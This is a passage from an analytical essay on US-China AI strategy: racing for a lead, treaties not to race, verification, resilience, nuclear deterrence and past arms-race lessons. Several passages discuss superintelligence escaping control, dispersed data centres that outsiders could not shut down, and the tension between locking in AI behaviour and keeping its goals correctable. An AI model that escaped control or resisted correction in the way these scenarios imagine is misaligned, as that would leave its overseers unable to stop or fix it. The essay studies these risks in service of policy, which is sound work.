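| Six-month lead, rival keeps its usual pace | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Two-month lead, rival keeps its usual pace | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Rival 4 months ahead |

The fourth row is probably closest to the actual situation. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead at about six months, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more". That is less than the year or two Amodei would like. Anthropic thinks the United States could lead by 12 to 24 months by 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, this would require Washington to close the gaps in its controls on chips and cloud computing and to stop distillation, in which a developer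 trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these measures because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Theft is the greatest threat to the plan, because stealing the finished model erases nearly all of the lead, however long it was. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself considered it close to trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, so he wanted them locked down at once. Brundage wrote a year later that leading companies were still far from ready to stop skilled state attackers. He added that states which stole a model would be limited mainly by the computing power they had to run and adapt it. Export controls on chips would therefore also limit what a state could do with a stolen model. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant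 factor within American control.

A rival could also speed up. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and that a less cautious state could go through recursive self-improvement faster. On the other hand, *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests, as speculation, that a rival learning from American models might slow down when those models stop improving. If *k* fell to one half, a six-month lead would allow a one-year pause. But a rival that depends on copying also copies well, which keeps the lead short.

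Many safety measures do not require a pause in development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Taking 2 per cent off the advantage would reduce it from ten to one to about 9.8 to one. This is a good reply to the claim that any regulation would make America lose to China, but it does not cover a six-month halt during recursive self-improvement, which is the main reason Aschenbrenner wants the lead.

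The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that the rival might attack the leader during the pause instead of continuing to work. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" at the start, and Bauschard warns that China could see a large American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. This makes the timing of the proposed deal awkward, because the United States has the most to offer once it is clearly about to win, which is also when its rivals have the least time left to stop it.

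### Would the leader spend its lead?

Even a long and secure lead does nothing for safety if the leader uses it to get further ahead. The American lead over China belongs to several companies that are racing one another, and one that pauses for six months may lose its place to another. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax safeguards if others do. He adds that outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months.

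Amodei's second step is meant to solve this problem, and in November he proposed legislation that would require testing, auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also admits that a company which leads in order to set a good example "also accelerates the field". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the winning company decide the pace. Outside evaluators partly meet this objection, provided that the company cannot choose lenient ones or ignore their findings.

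The US government has been much clearer about wanting to get ahead than about what it would do with a lead. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for the Manhattan-style programme in 2024, wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. The administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy that supports the plan, expects the contest to depend largely on who innovates and wins users around the world fastest. A lead in users may bring money and influence, but a government can't use it to gain six months for alignment work.

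Amodei's essay did not change the official view. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and a voluntary accord with the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does favour steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down broader cooperation. This policy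 could still produce a lead that somebody later uses for safety, but it leaves that decision mostly to companies with strong reasons to keep going.

### What the winner could do

Even if the strategy works and the United States reaches superintelligence first, with time to spare, other countries would still have borne the accident risk without any say in how carefully the Americans worked. They would also depend on American promises. In Aschenbrenner's deal, the United States promises not to interfere in its rivals' affairs, but a state that could disarm all the others would face no penalty for breaking its word.

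Aschenbrenner cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, since the United States shared peaceful nuclear technology with countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. The history supports him only in part, because the United States persuaded many weaker states to accept limits but did not persuade its main rival, the Soviet Union. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, when both superpowers were heavily armed and wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries.

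The winner might also abuse its power at home. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator could replace soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders or join a revolt, with robots that always obey. Such robots would remove the same check on an elected government. He recognizes that anyone with superintelligence would be tempted to crush opposition, but hopes Americans will follow the framers of their constitution and let very different values flourish. Amodei shares the worry. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that his June 2026 essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny.

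Supporters of an American lead can reply that courts, elections and a free press make abuse less likely in the United States than in China, where the Communist Party faces none of these checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but it matters less if the two countries could agree that neither should try to win.

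## Agreeing not to race because the hazard is shared

Supporters of a third strategy want the United States and China to agree that neither will build superintelligence while the dangers remain so great. They argue mainly that a race would defeat its own purpose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases this argument on two premises that supporters of racing already accept: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

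### How a race could defeat its purpose

The first premise holds only if AI improves so suddenly that other states cannot keep up, and if it also undoes their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the military benefits came gradually, rivals could build their own systems or interfere in time. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both conditions were met, a racing state would risk war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home, and would have to avoid all three to win.

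Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might stay secret, but its power use, building sites and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Theft of the model would erase the American lead, yet a rival that wants to stop the project may turn to force if it can't steal the model. Fear of nuclear retaliation might deter a rival that sees the danger, but they answer that such a rival could try a limited strike, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed small.

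The premises also imply a higher accident risk. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and to stay ahead of all its rivals it would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need more capable systems to study. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true but point out that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Many safety methods are also tests for whether a system has become too dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that cannot stop without losing the race.

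The first premise also implies a danger that the winner will abuse its power at home. A race would make this danger worse because the government would build the system quickly and in secret, without asking the public. But the danger should worry citizens more than rulers, since whoever expects to control the system stands to gain from it, so it is probably the weakest of the three reasons for a government to hold back.

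It is easier for a critic to accept the argument's premises and dispute the odds than to deny that superintelligence would bring dominance, because denying that also removes the main reason to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement would change their decision if it lowered the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent.

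### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question the first premise. They picture AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, so it would need a large lead. Theft and sabotage would make that lead hard to keep, and catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier. Even a large lead might not quickly produce military power, because that depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced slowly. An intelligence recursion could open a wide gap, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no government would hold the advantage. They regard none of these points as conclusive.

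If they are right, rivals have less reason to start a preventive war, which weakens part of Katzke and Futerman's case. But a state would also gain less by cheating on an agreement. The case against racing is weakest when a state expects a large advantage that falls short of dominance and that no rival would fight a war to prevent. Many governments may see AI this way. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence, so they are not arguing that the United States should stop competing with China in AI altogether.

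### Restraint as a problem of trust

Supporters of racing often treat the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone and races only if it expects the other to race.

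Let *N* be the value to a state if neither side races, *U* its value if it races alone, *R* if both race and *L* if only the rival races. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Provided that *N* is greater than *U*, and *R* greater than *L*, holding back is the better choice when

*q* > (*R* − *L*) / ((*R* − *L*) + (*N* − *U*)).

The first four rows of the table follow Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's step-by-step revision of the usual case for racing. The last column applies the formula to their numbers and to Katzke and Futerman's.

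| Assumptions | *N* | *U* | *R* | *L* | How likely the rival's restraint must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No probability is high enough |
| A race between two states is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No probability is high enough |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even certainty gives only a tie |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Above 33 per cent |
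| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Above 11 per cent |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that little beyond the order of their numbers is meaningful, so the percentages are only illustrative. The second row still shows that making a two-sided race more dangerous does not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma as long as each state would rather win alone than see both stop. Leaders who think alignment is easy and an attack unlikely will probably want to win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". An agreement therefore depends on both persuading governments that winning is dangerous and assuring them that the other side will comply.

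### Giving safety research away

Because one country's loss of control could destroy both, each side gains when the other's AI becomes safer. Suppose an American project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, a Chinese project has a 30 per cent chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. The United States could raise that to 66.5 per cent by halving its own risk, or to 76.5 per cent by helping China halve the Chinese risk. With these invented numbers, Americans gain more from safer Chinese AI than from the same proportional improvement in their own.

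This gives a state reason to publish safety research even without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and think joint work on AI safety might succeed where attempts to restrict AI fail. They also describe the "unilateralist's curse," in which many developers could each cause a catastrophe, so the least cautious one decides whether everybody runs the risk. With safety research, one careful state could instead find a solution and give it to the rest.

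Sharing safety methods has limits. A method that makes AI obey its users also makes it more useful to an army, and a government that feels safer may decide to develop AI faster. Rendall and colleagues note that developers can build AI more quickly and easily if they ignore safety. A racing state might therefore accept a safety method that barely slows it down but refuse one that delays it by six months. To get both sides to use methods that slow them down, governments would need an agreement and some way to check that the other side was using them too.

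### Checking compliance

Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but what they see may help their own government attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that arms control works best when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

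AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need unusually large data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. States could also keep the computers used for training separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn fewer secrets. Large data centres are a doubtful sign of such a project if AI systems do the research themselves, because satellite pictures would not show whether a data centre was running that research or an ordinary consumer service.

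Inspectors would therefore need several methods at once. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites and other national intelligence with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, which contain many overlapping measures, as many as a hundred in a single source.

Better algorithms pose a harder problem, because they let developers get the same performance from less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect this to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose an agreement caps training at one hundredth of the computing power that superintelligence would need with today's methods. If better algorithms divide that requirement by three each year, it falls below the cap in just over four years. If the agreement also slows research,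 so that the requirement is divided by only 1.5 each year, this takes about 11 years. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why some proposals limit research as well as chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states restrict research that advances frontier AI or threatens verification methods. Inspectors would use non-invasive checks to see what researchers were working on. The restrictions could end once, for example, alignment research had a record of success over several years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would not have to watch every programmer. Automating AI research could help inspectors, who may be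 able to find the computers that automated researchers need, but it could also hinder them, because a secret project with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers.

In reply to the objection about algorithms, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that frontier AI may still need large computer clusters, which are relatively easy to monitor. This is plausible for the most advanced systems, but an agreement must also stop anyone from building AI that reaches a fixed level of danger, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year.

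The growth of computing power has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which growing computing power lets a country that secretly resumes work reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one worked example, the two countries can sustain cooperation for about 19 months. Gan also finds that a paused leader keeps its lead for longer than the size of the gap suggests, because a follower that learns from the leader has less left to learn as it catches up. Agreements would probably last longer if they limited the growth of computing power as well as its use.

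Opinions differ on how much enforcement an agreement would need. Katzke and Futerman think governments would need little once they understood the danger, because a state that expected its rival to comply would have no reason to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. The second view is safer, since a government may change its mind about the danger or be replaced by one that never believed in it. The 2025 draft agreement starts with diplomacy and sanctions but also cites cases in which countries intervened to stop violations of arms control. An agreement backed by the threat of intervention keeps some of the conflict risk of MAIM, though rivals who had negotiated the limits would at least know what those limits were.

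### Is China racing?

How much trust an agreement requires depends partly on what each side believes the other is already doing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, studied the claim that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. He concluded that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and found no support for it in Chinese leaders' public statements or in the available evidence on investment. Writing in 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum described conditions they would mostly not expect in a real race: governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers let anyone download many leading models.

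Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That evidence is now weaker, because in November 2026 CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American curbs on AI chips.

Those who think China is a serious competitor for superintelligence, such as Aschenbrenner and Amodei, base their case largely on what China could do. China also shows some signs of growing interest. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

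The two sides are partly answering different questions. China plainly competes in AI, but the public evidence does not show a national programme to reach superintelligence first, though it might not reveal a secret one. Commercial competition could also bring companies close to superintelligence even if neither government made it a goal. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in exaggerating it. That is a reason to check the industry's claims, though it does not make them false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry most that the belief that China is racing will be self-fulfilling, because China has more reason to race if it expects the United States to do so.

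### American and Chinese diplomacy in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expected Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from the talks, which is a reason to hold them that does not depend on goodwill. Each side may therefore be careful about how much it reveals.

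Fear of catastrophe had moved AI to the top of the agenda by the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Amodei had just called for a slowdown. Trump responded that a smart president was all it took to rein in AI, according to a New York Times report cited by Rendall and colleagues. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. However, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Trump was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according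 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plans in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. Neither country promised to slow down. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

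The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

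A shared hazard makes exchanging test methods attractive, because each side becomes safer when the other finds faults in its own systems. The military principle addresses interstate conflict risk more directly, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer had weighed a machine's advice or merely approved it. None of these steps limits what either country may build. They resemble the first stage of the 2025 draft agreement, which begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions later. Even this stage depends on relations that could worsen quickly. Analysts told CNA that the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test the détente.

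## Making the rivalry stable through resilience and restraint

The talks of 2026 may never produce a binding agreement, and a state that threatens sabotage may start the war it hopes to prevent. Supporters of a fourth strategy want governments to make sure that neither side fears sudden defeat, using steps each can take by itself without threatening sabotage or waiting for a treaty.

### Why fear of defeat matters

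Suppose a state is considering a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme. Let *a* be the chance, in the state's own estimation, that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Let *b* be the chance that the rival would then use it to destroy the state, and *e* the chance that an attack now would prevent this. If *V* is what the state would lose by being destroyed, and *W* is the expected cost of attacking, including any war that followed, an attack makes sense only when

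*a* × *b* × *e* × *V* > *W*.

Well-protected data centres lower *e*. Nuclear forces that could survive an attack by a superintelligent opponent lower *a*, and a believable promise of restraint lowers *b*. Because the chances multiply, several moderate improvements can have a large effect. If all three start at 50 per cent, their product is 12.5 per cent. Halving each cuts it to about 1.6 per cent, although the state is still far from certain that it is safe. These invented figures show why supporters prefer several imperfect measures to one decisive one. A government can also begin most of these measures alone, and many would be useful even if AI turned out less powerful than people expect.

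All three chances are leaders' estimates. *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that RAND ran six times to test how such beliefs affect decisions. Players advising the US president learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Their willingness to consider steps that might destabilize relations with China depended on how much they thought the first state to reach AGI would gain.

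### AGI Rideout

In nuclear strategy, a force rides out an attack if enough of it survives to strike back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply this idea to AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not derail its progress, and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

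Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The most important was the secure second strike, which made it safe to wait in a crisis. The parallel is imperfect because a data centre that survives an attack does not retaliate. Its survival still denies the attacker the goal of the attack, and the country's armed forces supply the threat of retaliation.

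Mueller described the defensive measures in more detail in a chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. A state could intercept attacks, strengthen its facilities, hide them or mislead the attacker about where they are, and keep spare capacity, some of it in allied countries. Most of these measures add little offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new missiles would. But they are expensive, and private companies may resist paying for them. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender has left unprotected, such as a power line or a key researcher.

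Secret sabotage is a further problem. If a state would lose almost nothing by attacking a laboratory this way, *W* is close to zero, and even a small chance of success may tempt it. Mueller therefore considers the ability to trace attacks clearly desirable, since an attacker that expects to be exposed must also expect retaliation.

An anonymous blog critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), warns that China might see stronger defences as preparation for a bid for dominance. It also finds a contradiction in the Rideout paper, which questions whether states can tell when a rival is approaching AGI but, according to the critique, proposes a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time. Spies can observe the factories and trials that a new missile or drone needs, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. It is more serious for cyberweapons, which need neither.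 The critique's best objection is that if AI improved itself quickly enough, a rival might gain new capabilities faster than others could counter them.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, who also rejects MAIM, proposes a broader strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad, including signs of misuse and loss of control, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, protect essential services and train people to carry on when systems fail.

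Mazarr thinks this can work because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. Scientists must validate discoveries, and manufacturers must produce whatever an AI designs. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, may be too complex for intelligence alone to master. A state might therefore lead in one area without gaining an absolute advantage. He adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts also see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

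He accepts that a single, profound threshold would change this assessment. The recent acceleration Amodei describes makes such a threshold harder to dismiss. Faster research would not by itself remove the delays in testing and manufacturing, but it could make leaders doubt they had time to respond.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a sudden lead in AI might not let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. He gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won a war between major powers. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares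 more about the outcome, and a country defending its existence cares a great deal.

To escape from this situation, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in one blow or stop nearly every weapon launched in reply. Destroying those forces would mean finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. In a hypothetical case, an attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent per launcher, there would be nearly one chance in five that at least one survived. Decoys would make the real task harder.

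A cyberattack could undermine this calculation by disabling many launchers through a single flaw. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* raises the possibility of a "splendid first cyber strike" by a state whose AI was extremely good at finding weaknesses in enemy defences. In response, Fearon suggests disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks as thoroughly as possible and protecting the remaining radio links with encryption and random codes printed on paper. He adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

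He thinks near-perfect missile defence would not end deterrence either, because a state could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. For example, it could smuggle small devices into the other country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

Some may reply that a superintelligence might defeat these defences by a method no human can foresee. Fearon compares this reasoning to "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If people can imagine any power, they can always imagine one that defeats the latest defence. He argues that the only rational policy would then be to destroy AI research everywhere. Racing to acquire such powers would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them.

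Fearon also suggests some limits that would apply to any intelligence. It would have to obey the laws of physics. If a general chose a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI could not know the result beforehand. It also could not reliably predict a complex event, such as the course of a war, without information that nobody has. But Fearon admits that he does not know what could be done if an AI learned to brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

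These limits are good reason to doubt that superintelligence would certainly disarm a nuclear power. A surprise is still possible, but a state with several kinds of nuclear forces would lose all of them only if the attacker found a weakness in each. Fearon acknowledges that the countermeasures states would use to preserve deterrence could bring new dangers. Missiles that accept no signals after launch are safe from hackers, but nobody can call them back. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might be lost, stolen or discovered in the middle of a crisis. The risk of nuclear war could therefore increase even if nuclear deterrence survived advanced AI.

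### Could rivals believe a promise of restraint?

A government that doubted its own nuclear forces would worry more about the leading state's intentions. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten its rivals' existence even if AI gave it the power to do so. They call such a threat "trampling". They see restraint as a way to avoid a preventive war, not as a favour to China. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war against the Soviet Union.

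Such promises may fail for two reasons. A state that keeps its word today because it needs other countries may stop needing them once it has superintelligence. Its intentions may also change, either because new leaders take office or because the current ones come to like having so much power.

Economists and political scientists often look for a costly signal, an action too expensive for anyone who does not mean it. Many such signals would fail here because a government bears the same cost whatever it does later. If an aggressive government would gain *G* from domination and its signal costs *m*, it ends up with *G* − *m* if it dominates its rivals and −*m* if it does not, so the signal does not affect its decision. Patell and Guest add that an aggressive government would willingly send the signal, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack.

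The loss *m* affects the government's decision only if breaking its promise causes that loss. The government then has no reason to break the promise if *m* is at least as large as *G*. But domination might be worth more than any reputation. The table lists some of the measures that Patell and Guest consider.

| Measure | Why it might reassure a rival | Why the rival might still worry |
|---|---|---|
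| A public promise, with a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force | Leaders who broke it could lose support | Voters may forgive a broken promise that benefits them |
| AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries | The government could not use them for this purpose | Developers cannot make refusals fully reliable, and there may be secret systems |
| American AI chips housed abroad and used remotely | The host country could seize or destroy them | The United States might recapture them, or no longer need them |
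| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They could not start a war | Someone might deceive their sensors, and the country might have other weapons |

Patell and Guest describe the last two measures as speculative and far outside normal security policy. They are more optimistic when they consider rivals' uncertainty. China might doubt that AI can bring dominance at all, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. It might also expect to catch up later. In that case, a promise would only have to be convincing enough to make war look like the worse choice.

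American behaviour may undo the effect. In August, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged American officials to rehearse when and how they might halt Chinese work on AGI, using a simulated crisis. It also advised preparing to steal the technology if China got it first. A think tank does not speak for the government, but Chinese officials who read such advice have a reason to discount American promises. Mueller warns that foreign audiences tend to notice what fits their suspicions and to trust actions over words.

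### When the programme itself goes wrong

The greatest weakness of this strategy is accident risk. If a state lost control of a superintelligence, others might want to shut down its data centres at once. Hiding, dispersing and duplicating those data centres would make this harder. In the inequality above, a low *e* discourages an attack driven by fear of domination, but it also means outsiders probably could not stop a system that had escaped. Dispersal might even hinder the state's own engineers, who would have to find and switch off every copy.

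Supporters of resilience and restraint give this problem uneven attention. Mueller's 2025 chapter sets aside the possibility that AI might seize weapons and start a war by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency. Patell and Guest acknowledge that efforts to reduce the two dangers directly conflict. To guarantee that American AI would never help trample a rival, developers might have to lock in its behaviour across many generations of systems. Yet many researchers think people must be able to change an AI's goals to prevent accidents. A flaw in the locked-in behaviour could be very hard to correct.

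Mazarr offers more, since he wants intelligence agencies to watch for loss of control and includes alignment and control work in his resilience programme. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND's later "Freedom of Action" plan also calls for investment in AI safety, technology to verify possible agreements and emergency plans for crises. These measures would lower accident risk, but they do not address what a government should do about a hardened foreign programme whose owner has lost control and will not admit it.

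Another answer is that states will invest in safety out of self-interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent "normal AI accidents", a term he adapts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that failures are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. Such accidents reduce what a country gains from AI, so a slower but more resilient country could overtake the leader. Suppose AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. The first loses 40 a year to accidents and keeps 60. The second starts two years later but loses only 20 and keeps 80. Eight years after the first country starts, both have gained 480 in total, and the second then moves ahead.

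With these invented figures, a government that cared only about national power would still want fewer accidents. But Jackson's argument covers only futures between great abundance and human extinction. No country would recover from the worst kind of loss of control, so resilience would not benefit anyone afterwards.

Resilience can still help prevent the worst outcome if it applies to society as well as to data centres. A government may hesitate to switch off a dangerous AI when hospitals, banks and power companies depend on the same computers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that leaders are more likely to take such drastic steps if society can withstand the disruption. A country whose hospitals could work for a week without AI could more easily act on an early warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to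 AI as uneven and largely untested, so few countries may be ready for this.

Some writers would leave AI computers exposed to attack on purpose. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, imagines a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and chooses to enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Mueller observes that a state cannot maximize both the protection that deters attacks and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable enough, because its AI industry is large and mostly privately owned, with many duplicate parts. A state could instead defend its data centres against foreign attack and keep a well-tested way to shut them down itself. Its rivals would then have to trust it to notice the danger and shut the data centres down in time.

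## Whether earlier weapons also endangered their makers

Rendall and colleagues regard falling behind and going to war as dangers of an AI race that are familiar from past arms races, and loss of control as a new one. If they are right, strategies designed for earlier weapons have little to offer against loss of control. But some earlier weapons also endangered the countries that built them, and physicists once worried that the first nuclear test might kill everyone.

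### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a group of American physicists was studying how to make a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1942 when one of them, Edward Teller, noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. The heat might fuse nuclei in the surrounding air, releasing enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity.

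A fusion reaction could spread through the air only if it heated the air faster than radiation cooled it. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, thought this very unlikely. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) points out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule it out before the first test in July 1945.

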